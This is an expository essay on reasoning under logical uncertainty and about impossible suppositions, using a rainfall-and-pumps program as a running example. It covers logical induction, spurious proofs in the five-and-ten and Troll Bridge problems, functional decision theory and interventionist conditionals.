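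The statistician L. J. Savage illustrated the complaint with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), quotes Savage's point that she can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. If the prize is a dollar, a blind guess is worth 10 cents, so computing the digit can gain her at most 90 cents. She would be foolish to spend five dollars on it.

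Hacking's remedy was to require certainty about a logical truth only from someone who knows that it is one. The rules of probability then apply to the possibilities that a person has not ruled out, which may include some that logic rules out. A predictor that knows only that D prints exactly one of the three numbers must have credences that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it then learns from a loop in the code that D never prints 3, it has to drop that possibility and rescale the others to 0.625 and 0.375.

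The logician Haim Gaifman similarly relaxed the theory in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004) by requiring consistency only within a limited stock of sentences that the reasoner can handle. If the stock for D contains the three sentences about its output and the sentence "D prints an odd number", then the predictor's credence in an odd number must be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. But its credence in "D prints 1" can stay below 1, because the proof would run through thousands of sentences about intermediate totals, which are outside the stock.

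These relaxations allow the predictor's credences, but they also allow far too many others. Credences of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 also add up to 1, and a predictor could hold them without any reason to favour 3. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of Hacking's approach, which leaves open what to believe about a logical relationship that one suspects but hasn't proved. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved statements. The model is relevant to Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a result with less than complete certainty. MacFie expects such proofs to be inherently subjective.

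Researchers at MIRI had one method that respected logical relationships, for example by keeping the credences in incompatible statements from adding up to more than 1. A second method learned from observed patterns, such as the even spread of pi's digits. Soares thought neither method was very interesting alone, but he was surprised that the simple versions of the two did not fit together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

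### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats credences as prices. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents for "D prints 2" represents a credence of 0.3. The predictor publishes new prices each day and has to buy or sell any share at its listed price.

A deductive process runs alongside the market and produces a slowly growing list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain every sentence that has a proof in ordinary arithmetic of at most n characters. The aim is for the prices to become sensible well before the sentences are proved.

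A trader is a rule that produces an order each day, such as "buy three shares of this and sell two of that". The order may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the order. This condition is needed because some sentences refer to their own price, such as "Today this sentence costs less than 50 cents." Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between, so it cannot profit at that price.

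The traders also have limited time. The time they take to produce the order for day n can grow with n, but only as fast as some polynomial, such as n² or 5n³, and not as fast as 2ⁿ.

Garrabrant and colleagues decide whether a trader is beating the market by valuing its cash and shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood to the sentences that the proved sentences still allow. Let V(n, w) be the value on day n under assignment w. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every n and w, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that the trader risks a limited amount for possible gains that have no limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and its prices are then those of a logical inductor.

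If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, a trader could buy one share a day. It might be a few dollars down when the proof appeared, but it would make 50 cents a day from then on, so it would exploit the market. A trader that sells one share of "D prints 2" for 30 cents, however, gains at most 30 cents. The criterion only forbids mistakes that a fast trader could profit from for ever, so it allows the predictor to have a credence of 0.3 in a false statement for a while, which the Dutch book argument did not.

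Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices, and their algorithm has three parts:

- It lists every polynomial-time trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. A program that runs out of time places no order. On day n the algorithm considers the first n traders on the list.
- It gives the traders budgets and adds their orders together into one combined trader. Trader k appears once for each budget of b dollars, with its orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b). The combined trader's losses can never exceed the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2 dollars.
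- It looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Imagine raising the price of everything this trader would buy and lowering the price of everything it would sell, within the range from 0 to 1. Since the orders vary continuously, a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at some set of prices this adjustment changes nothing. There the trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, so it can't profit.

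The algorithm uses brute-force search to approximate these prices closely enough that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and so at most a dollar in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader would exploit it too, and its gains would grow without limit. Since they can't exceed a dollar, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

### What the prices learn

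Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their other results from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false. Suppose the price of "D prints 2" kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy a share at the bottom, sell it at the top and repeat this for ever. No trader can do that to a logical inductor, so the price of every sentence must settle towards a limit. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability, and every provable sentence has price 1 and every refutable one has price 0. The price of "D prints 1" therefore eventually approaches a dollar.

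Getting the provable sentences right would not be very useful on its own, because a predictor could do it by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appeared. The more useful results are about the predictor's credences before the proofs appear, across long sequences of similar sentences.

Suppose the engineers write a program like D for each town in an endless list, and call the programs D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. Anyone can copy out the code of Dₙ quickly, but the deductive process reaches its output only on day 2ⁿ. On day 30, the output of D₃₀ is still more than a billion days away.

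Suppose also that all these programs print 1, 2 or 3. Nobody can prove this in general, but running any one of the programs proves it for that program. The price of "Dₙ prints 1, 2 or 3" on day n must then approach a dollar as n grows, however long after day n the run finishes. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 5 cents and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

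The market's prices also come to reflect that the outputs exclude one another. If the prices for the three possible outputs of Dₙ added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each, later pay out exactly $1, and keep the difference. The three prices on day n must therefore approach a total of $1, even though they don't indicate which output is right.

Frequencies are the best justification for numbers like those in the original example. Suppose that half of the programs print 1, 30% print 2 and 20% print 3, and that these proportions also hold in any infinite selection of programs that a polynomial-time rule can pick out, even with the help of the market's prices. Such a sequence is pseudorandom for the market. The prices of the three outputs of Dₙ on day n must then approach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If "Dₙ prints 2" kept costing 40 cents, a trader that sold one share each time would pay out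 a dollar in 30% of cases and gain 10 cents a share on average.

The prices must also reflect easy clues. Suppose a quarter of the programs have a flood year in the first line of their rainfall records, and half of these print 3, compared with a tenth of the rest. The overall frequency of 3 is still 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. But a trader that reads the first line could beat a flat price of 20 cents by buying when it finds a flood year and selling when it doesn't. If there are no further clues that a fast rule could use, the price of "Dₙ prints 3" must approach 50 cents for programs with the flood year and 10 cents for the others.

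A good predictor can look bad for long stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of pi is even. Without the digit, 50% is the right credence for each sentence. But after a block of a billion true sentences, the predictor's record will consist of 50% credences in sentences that were nearly all true. The market has a firmer guarantee on selections of sentences where a fast method can find out whether each one is true before the next prediction is due. On these, the average difference between price and truth must shrink to zero.

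### One program, and a date to build by

The town has only one program, D, rather than an endless list, and it has to choose a scheme by some date. A logical inductor's guarantees are very weak here, because a trader can't make unlimited gains from errors on a few days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if you set every price on the 23rd day to zero. If the town consulted it that day, it would give every possible output of D a probability of zero.

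There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were provable. The computer could then search for a proof of the sentence while also searching for a margin that the price was outside after the calculated day. If the sentence is provable, the first search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar, so the second search eventually finds such a margin. Either way the computer would find out whether the sentence is provable, but a classic result of logic shows that no computer can do this for every sentence of arithmetic. D is an easier case because the engineers know that it stops. They could wait until the deductive process had carried out all of D's steps, but then the process would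 have run D.

The results about frequencies require the deductive process to settle each output eventually. It may take 2ⁿ days to settle the output of Dₙ, but then the shares pay. Suppose instead that it never settles any of these outputs, because nobody runs the programs or finds a shortcut. A trader that sells overpriced shares of "Dₙ prints 2" can no longer show a profit, because as far as anyone has proved, every program might print 2, and in that case the trader's losses grow without limit. The trader therefore doesn't meet the definition of exploitation, and a price of 98 cents can persist even if the true frequency is 30%.

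Even without settlement, trading would still constrain the prices somewhat. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 on every remaining assignment of truth values, although neither sentence ever pays out by itself. Similarly, if the predictor had only a proof that D prints one of three outputs, the prices for those outputs would still have to add up to a dollar, but this would allow prices as lopsided as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Without settlement, the market therefore imposes roughly the same constraints that Hacking and Gaifman required. For a program that people leave unrun on principle, this seems the more serious limitation, since even unlimited thinking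 time would not remove it.

Other limits apply to every computable method. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general statement should approach certainty about it. The market can't always do this. It comes to assign a high probability to each Dₙ printing 1, 2 or 3, but if the statement that they all do has no proof, its price must converge to less than a dollar, even if it reaches a dollar on particular days. No computable method can satisfy Gaifman's condition and also approach logically consistent beliefs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents limitative results for computable inductive logics, which assign probabilities to statements based on evidence.

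Nobody is likely to use the 2016 algorithm for practical problems. A reviewer of one of the earlier MIRI papers objected that methods which go through all proofs take exponential time and would become unmanageable before they gave any reasonable probabilities. Soares replied that practicality was not the aim. The existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable and didn't cover mathematical conjectures, so he considered even an algorithm with a doubly exponential running time to be progress.

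The algorithm also cannot direct its effort toward the questions that matter to a decision. A proof of whether D prints 1 was far more useful to the town than a proof of whether it prints 3, but a logical inductor gives neither question priority.

A more practical approach is to divide the program into parts. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) describes someone whose program is too complex to survey as a whole, but who has credences about how its parts behave. It gives a formal system for combining these into a credence about the whole program. The uncertainty is about which account of the program's behaviour is correct, not about randomness within the program.

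The simplest version of this reasoning for D takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose D adds up the rainfall and then converts the total into a number of pumps. The predictor has a credence of 0.8 that the total is under 900 millimetres, and 0.9 that the conversion gives one pump for any total under 900. If both are true, D prints 1. However the two statements are related, the credence that both are true must be at least 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The predictor should therefore raise its credence in "D prints 1" from 0.5 to at least 0.7, without running either part of D. This result is only as reliable as the 0.8 and the 0.9, which the predictor must get some other way.

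### Supposing a statement in the market

Garrabrant and colleagues apply conditionalization to prices instead of credences. They divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ and cap the result at 1. They need the cap because a market's early prices may not yet reflect the fact that "φ and ψ" can't be more likely than ψ. For example, if "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents on day 17 and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 12.

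Although the early conditional prices can be nonsensical, they behave well in the long run. If one supposes ψ every day, the prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, so they converge, learn patterns and track frequencies as before. One can keep adding assumptions this way indefinitely. One can even start with a market without the axioms of arithmetic and turn it into a logical inductor for arithmetic by supposing those axioms.

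This is enough for supposing statements that are consistent with the predictor's axioms, but "D prints 2" is not consistent with them. While deduction is still far from D's output, the predictor can compute the ratio, and its figure of 0.6 for a shortage of money may be a reasonable summary of what it knows about pumps and budgets. As the proof that D prints 1 comes closer, both prices in the ratio shrink towards zero, and a small error in either can change the answer greatly. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers about impossible circumstances among the things a good reasoner should provide, but they say it is unclear whether their own method provides them.

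The theorem about conditional prices covers this case only vacuously. Whether a trader exploits the market depends on the value of its shares under the assignments that the proved sentences allow. Once the list of proved sentences includes both the supposition that D prints 2 and the proved result that it prints 1, the list allows no assignments. The shares then have no value to compare with any bound, so no trader can exploit the market, whatever the prices are. The predictor could put the chance of a shortage at 0, 0.6 or 1 and still meet the criterion.

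## Does supposing a wrong output lead to contradiction?

Arithmetic proves that D prints 1, because a proof only has to write out the steps of the run. A predictor that adds "D prints 2" to what it can prove therefore has a contradiction on its hands, and in ordinary logic a contradiction makes every statement provable. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Take any statement, such as "pumps are free":

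1. D prints 1. (This follows from the code.)
2. D prints 1, or pumps are free. (An "or" statement needs only one true part.)
3. D does not print 1. (This follows from the supposition, since D prints only one number.)
4. Pumps are free. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)

The same four lines would prove that a pump costs a billion dollars. The predictor can therefore answer the town's question both ways, proving that the town can afford two pumps and that it can't.

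A weak predictor never reaches line 1. If D's run takes a billion steps and the predictor can write only a million lines of proof, it will work out a sensible price for two pumps long before it meets any contradiction. A stronger predictor reaches line 1, and its answers about two pumps become worthless, which is odd because being better at mathematics doesn't normally make answers worse.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P equalled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This would still seem right even if somebody proved that P does not equal NP. But by explosion, that proof would equally support the claim that encryption would be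 fine if P equalled NP.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example of the trouble is about an agent that reasons about its own action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. It knows its own program, A, and the program of its universe, U:

- A spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.
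- U outputs whatever A outputs.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five dollars, even though ten is more and one would expect the search to fail.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem is that if a system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then it can prove P:

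□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P, even though it seems that a sound system should be able to prove this for every statement.

Now let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The second half looks false, but the argument goes through:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
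2. Then the agent finds a proof of it, given enough time. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5.
3. U therefore outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10. An "if" statement with a false "if" part counts as true in logic, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent has both programs in front of it, so it can prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
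7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

The agent's logic is correct. P is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof stays valid.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument blurs two meanings of "the agent proves P". P might be provable in the agent's theory even if the agent's search doesn't find a proof, and step 2 requires the search to find one. The objection is fair, but limiting the length of proofs is not enough to block the argument, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge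 and belief that avoid the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for agents that reason about themselves.

### When the output belongs to another program

This has little to do with D. The agent's proof helps make its own conclusion true, because the agent takes the five after finding the proof, but nothing the predictor proves about D can affect what D prints. The contradiction comes from tracing D's steps without using Löb's theorem, so it would still arise in a logic that avoids the theorem.

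Proofs about D's output are also harder to prevent than an agent's proofs about its own actions. An agent can keep itself from proving what it will do by following a "chicken rule": if it proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. As long as its logic is consistent, it will never find such a proof, since finding one would make the conclusion false. The predictor can't use this rule for D, because it can't make D print 2 after proving that D doesn't.

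Soares and Fallenstein discuss an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for an action that provably leads to each one, and returns the first such action it finds. This works well when the algorithm is reasoning about itself. If arithmetic proved that the algorithm would not take some action, then by explosion arithmetic would also prove that this action led to the best outcome. The algorithm would then have to take either that action, which would be a contradiction, or another action that provably led to the best outcome. So a spurious proof wouldn't make it choose an action that leads to a worse outcome.

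The algorithm can fail when it reasons about a different program. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the actions High, Med and Low lead to scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves that the score would be 3 if the program did. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it names Med as the best action. The same problem can arise for D, because arithmetic can refute two of its three possible outputs.

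### Stopping before the contradiction

Since the weak predictor gave sensible answers, one might limit the strong predictor to consequences that have a short proof from the supposition. Suppose it ignores proofs of more than a million lines. It can still derive the price of two pumps, which takes a few lines, but it never reaches the contradiction, because the proof that D prints 1 takes a billion lines.

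This works only if no short proof rules out one of D's possible outputs. Somebody may notice that D's last loop always leaves an odd number, and prove it in fifty lines. Supposing that D prints 2 then leads to a contradiction, from which a few more lines will prove anything about two pumps. The predictor can still suppose that D prints 3, because 3 is odd, so which suppositions work depends on how the engineers happened to write the code. The town could lower the limit to forty lines, but it would lose every consequence about pumps that takes more than forty lines to prove.

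Searching for short proofs first doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that does this and acts on the first comparison it finds. In the simple universe it takes the ten, since it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But one can replace the universe with a program that does exactly the same thing and is harder to predict. The legitimate proof then gets longer, while the spurious proof barely does because it avoids the complicated part, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

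### Using credences instead of proofs

A predictor that uses conditional credences avoids logical explosion because it never adds "D prints 2" to its axioms. But once it is certain that D prints 1, the formula for credences conditional on "D prints 2" divides by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the obvious response, never becoming quite certain of the output, makes the answers defined but not reasonable. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that if it went right, it would be insane, which would have all sorts of bad consequences, so it goes left. If that is its only reason, something has gone wrong, because it ignores where the paths lead.

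The same thing can happen with D. Say the predictor has traced the whole program twice and got 1 both times. It keeps a credence of 0.001 in "D prints 2", nearly all of which covers the possibility that it made the same mistake twice. If it then supposes that D prints 2, it will mostly conclude that its arithmetic is unreliable and start to doubt its figures for the price of pumps. That is a sensible reaction to learning that D prints 2, but the town learns nothing from it about two pumps.

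The credences can also be wrong from the start. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* applies Garrabrant and colleagues' market in mathematical statements to the five-and-ten problem. The market cancels conditional bets if their condition turns out false. If one trader starts with most of the money, it can use bets on what happens if the agent takes the ten to push the expected payoff of the ten below that of the five. The agent then takes the five, so the market cancels the bad bets, and the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The market would likewise cancel every bet on what follows if D prints 2 if that condition turned out false.

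A partial remedy for an agent's own actions is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that the bets sometimes count. But taking an action at random can have different results from taking it on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read her intentions. A random theft might profit her, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a settled policy of stealing would lose her the job. The remedy does not apply to D, because a run would print 1 every time.

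Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, gives a stronger argument against conditional credences. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take another route for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, making the payoff −10, but only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

The agent uses a version of the chicken rule. If it has a credence of 0 that it will cross, it crosses, and if it has a credence of 0 that it won't, it doesn't. This ensures the formula for conditional credence works whenever the agent needs it. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the higher expected value, and it doesn't cross if the two values are equal. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as dumb. Let P be "if the agent crosses, the result is −10".

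1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent believes whatever it can prove, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the other route.
2. Suppose that it crosses anyway. It can't have done so for the expected value, so it must have followed the chicken rule.
3. Then the troll blows up the bridge, and the result is −10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent is therefore certain that the bridge would blow up, and it never crosses. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its payoff by only 0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain, not as a small risk of bad logic to weigh against a gain of 10. A logical inductor that also explores at random may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

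A commenter thought it was perfectly sane to refuse to cross a bridge that blows up under crazy people if crossing would show that you were crazy. Demski replied that a chess player judging a move has to work out what would happen on the board before asking what sort of player would make it. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because she avoids it.

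The chess comparison is the part of the argument that applies to D. With conditional credences, supposing an output means updating on it as evidence, and the better the predictor knows D, the more that evidence is about the predictor's own mistakes. For agents, Demski describes a catch-22 in which dropping the chicken rule allows spurious proofs again, while keeping it leads to the troll. He suggests that escaping it may require a full account of logical counterfactuals. Methods based on proof length aren't an obvious alternative, because the troll was originally an argument against them.

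### Cutting the right links

Alice could suppose that an intervention had set off the fire alarm without concluding that there was a fire. If the predictor could similarly cut the link between D's code and D's output, it could suppose that D prints 2 without the proof that D prints 1 leading to a contradiction.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) needs a cut like this for agents. Under the theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best, because something else may compute the same function. Suppose two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who treats the other's choice as fixed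 will defect, so both end up with $1,000. An agent who supposes a different output for their shared function will see that both choices change together, and will cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that all but one of these suppositions are impossible, and say the main drawback of their theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They do give a condition that any account should meet. When the agent supposes a different output, she should change everything that depends on the output and nothing else.

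They explain the condition with calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both work out 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. If the sum came out differently, both displays would change, and so would the note of a scribe in Paris who copies one of them. But if both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, because if the scribe had bought a green one, the other would still be pink.

We can draw this as a graph in which D's output is a node with arrows to everything that depends on it. To suppose that D prints 2, the predictor cuts the arrows into that node, sets its value to 2, and updates everything that depends on it. The code and the rainfall records stay the same.

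Nobody has a rule for drawing the arrows. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a reasoner could recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately scrambled code. Even a reliable way to spot copies would not be enough, because an opponent might copy the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, and other programs might match the agent's output without referring to the agent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also concludes that functional decision theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

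Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if only finitely many pairs of primes differed by 2, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know which, so they are in the position of the weak predictor. The example would be more convincing if they could still reason this way after seeing a proof.

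Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that replacing an agent's function with one that really gives the supposed output gains nothing over the impossible supposition. The same problem arises if we suppose that the town had a different program that really does print 2. Someone who had predicted the old function would have to predict as if the old function behaved like the new one, or the supposition would lose the connection that made it useful. For D, this means putting the new program's output everywhere that D's output matters, which requires the list of places that the graph was supposed to provide.

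*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to derive the graph from logic itself. Its nodes are statements, and each link is a single inference step from one statement to an equivalent one, so a proof is a path. Removing only "D prints 1" from this graph doesn't work, because the predictor would soon prove it again by another path, for example through "it is not the case that D does not print 1". The paper therefore proposes cutting a set of statements such that every proof of the unwanted fact passes through at least one of them, and reversing some of those statements.

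This stops the predictor from deriving the truth again, but it leaves open which set of statements to cut. For D, the set might contain every statement about the final number. It might instead contain every statement about the rainfall total, which would leave the conversion from rain to pumps intact. Cutting either set blocks the proof that D prints 1, but the two choices lead to different worlds. The post's author got stuck here and suspected that a single supposition may be too little information to determine an answer.

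### Keeping the early ignorance

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* observes that a predictor's early credences are often better for supposing things than its later ones. The early credences leave the output uncertain, so the formula works, but they also contain little information about anything else. The paper proposes combining the early uncertainty about the output with the later information about everything else. Differential privacy adds noise to data so that people can use it without learning much about any one individual, and here the individual fact to protect is the output.

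A simple case uses D and ignores the output 3. Let Y be the statement "the records contain no flood year". The early predictor assigns Y a probability of 0.8 if D prints 1 and 0.4 if D prints 2, so learning Y directly would make it more confident that D prints 1. Suppose it instead receives a signal that is always on if Y is true and D prints 2, on half the time if Y is true and D prints 1, and always off if Y is false. The signal then has a 0.4 chance of being on whichever number D prints. When the signal comes on, the predictor learns that Y is true, but its credences in the two outputs don't change.

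The post's author later added a warning that it has major flaws. Its theorem and examples don't work with the quantity the predictor is supposed to maximise, and much depends on someone choosing a suitable variable to carry the later knowledge. For D, it is also unclear how long ago "early" should be. The credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 came from a first look at the code, and there is no special reason to use the credences from that moment rather than from an hour before or after.

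### Changing the program while it runs

Icard's interventions, which hold a variable at a chosen value while the program runs, avoid the contradiction. However, some ordinary rules for "if" statements fail with these interventions.

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, work out which rules still hold. Whatever one supposes is still true at the end, and anything that follows logically from a consequence is also a consequence. A few more principles hold for programs that are deterministic or always halt. But cautious monotonicity, a rule in nearly every other theory of conditionals, fails. It lets us infer "if A and B, then C" from "if A, then B and C". Bea and Cam, who each stay at home if the other is already on the way to help, are a counterexample.

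D could easily be another. Suppose that it starts with a count of three pumps and records a warning if three would be too expensive. It then removes pumps one at a time while there are more than the rain requires. In the normal run, it records the warning and ends at 1. Holding the count at 1 from the start changes what the program does, even though 1 is the correct output, because the count is never three and the warning is never recorded. If we hold the count at 2, there is always one pump too many, so the loop that removes pumps never ends and D never prints anything, although we supposed that it prints 2.

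Ibeling and Icard prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether an altered version will halt with a given result. Even if D halts, its altered versions may not. Tracing an altered version to the end may take as long as running D, or be as dangerous.

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) recovers the usual principles for a restricted class of programs. These programs write each variable at most once, variables influence only later ones, and holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway makes no difference. One could rewrite D in this style by giving each stage of the count its own variable. Setting the last of these to 2 would then not affect the loop or the warning.

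*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) presents a more recent framework that does not use interventions. It puts two or more worlds into a single probability distribution and specifies how much information they share, from none to all. One could pair the actual world with one where D prints 2 and let them share the weather, the prices and the town's budget. But the modeler has to decide that the weather is shared and the output is not. If "D prints 2" has probability 0 in the second world, conditioning on it is still undefined.

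### What depends on a program that nobody runs?

In the rewritten version of D, setting the last variable to 2 affects only what uses it afterwards. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, supposing a different output should change only what depends on the output. If nobody runs D, its output is never displayed or written down, so nothing physical seems to depend on it. The predictor should therefore make the same predictions about rain, prices and people whether it supposes 1, 2 or 3. The supposition should change only statements that refer to D, such as "the number that D prints is even" or "the town can afford as many pumps as D prints".

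This gives different answers from conditional credence. Suppose that the old storms damaged the town's roads, so heavy rain in the records suggests that the town has less money now. The predictor has a credence of 0.3 that the town can't pay for two pumps if D prints 1, 0.6 if D prints 2, and 0.8 if D prints 3. Supposing "D prints 2" as if it were news gives the familiar 0.6. If the physical world stays fixed, the predictor uses its overall credence that the town can't pay for two pumps, which is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.49. With similar assumptions about one pump and three, the results might be these:

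| Chance that the town can't pay | D prints 1 | D prints 2 | D prints 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed as news | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Supposed with the world held fixed | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

A town that has to choose a scheme without knowing D's output should use the first row, because the second row leaves out information about how D's number is connected to the town's finances. The earlier comparison of schemes relied on the same kind of information. The actual rain determines whether one pump will keep the town dry, and the town cares about D only because its output is evidence about the rain.

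The method in the second row still works once the answer is known. An engineer who has run D knows that it prints 1, so her credence that the town can't pay for two pumps is 0.3. If somebody asks her what would follow if D printed 2, she can answer 0.3. She doesn't have to divide by zero, and she never uses "D prints 2" as a premise about the world, so she can't derive a contradiction from it. Learning more also improves the answers this method gives. Hers is better than the ignorant predictor's 0.49 because she knows more about the town's money.

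Supposing a wrong output works here because "the town can't afford as many pumps as D prints" can be written as "the town has less than n times the price of a pump", with n standing for D's output, and this formula makes sense for any n. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when we describe a decision problem from outside, we have already divided it into an agent and a world with a gap where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of the task. Likewise, whoever writes n into the formula has already decided where D's output goes. That decision is often easy for a program that is never run, but it gets harder when something physical is connected to D.

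**Similar programs that somebody runs.** Suppose the next town has translated D into another programming language, with the same rainfall records, and run the translation. The screen showed a 1, so the town bought one pump. The two programs are like the two calculators, so if D printed 2, the screen would have shown a 2 and the town would have bought two pumps. Supposing that D prints 2 now changes physical predictions, and it conflicts with what people in the next town have seen.

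An exact translation is still a fairly clear case. It is less clear what to say if the next town's program does the same sums but rounds up where D rounds down. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the idea that an agent's logical control over similar agents should fall off quickly as they become less alike, and then ask how that would work. Even calculators may be relevant. D may include an instruction to add 412 and 389, a sum that many other machines have done. If D prints 2 because this sum came out differently, all of those machines would have displayed something else, but they are unaffected if only D's last step came out differently. "D prints 2" doesn't specify which of these happened, and Soares and Fallenstein leave open which laws of logic a program would break by giving an output other than its own.

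**Partial runs.** Suppose the engineers ran D for an hour and then stopped it. The disk contains a rainfall total of 870 millimetres, and D has one step left, which gives one pump for any total under 900. If the predictor supposes that D prints 3 while keeping the total at 870, it reaches a contradiction in one step. It can avoid this by supposing that the disk contains a larger total, but that changes a physical prediction. It can also keep the total and suppose that the last step works differently for D, but then D breaks its own rules.

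The predictor's own work can create the same problem. If it works out intermediate totals, its notes are physical objects that depend on part of D's calculation. The more closely it examines the code, the more of the world a different output might change. A predictor that has traced every step can still use the engineer's method, but only if it also holds its own notes fixed, even though they record how D arrives at 1.

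A contractor has guessed that D prints 2 and has ordered two pumps. How he guessed determines whether his order depends on D's output. If he knew only that most towns in the region need two pumps, his order and D's output are correlated because the weather influenced both, but he would have ordered the same number if D had printed something else. If he worked competently through half of the code, he is more like a slightly faulty calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect prediction still depends on the thing it predicts, only more weakly. They don't have a formula for how much more weakly, so the predictor can't work out how far to change the order when it supposes a different output.

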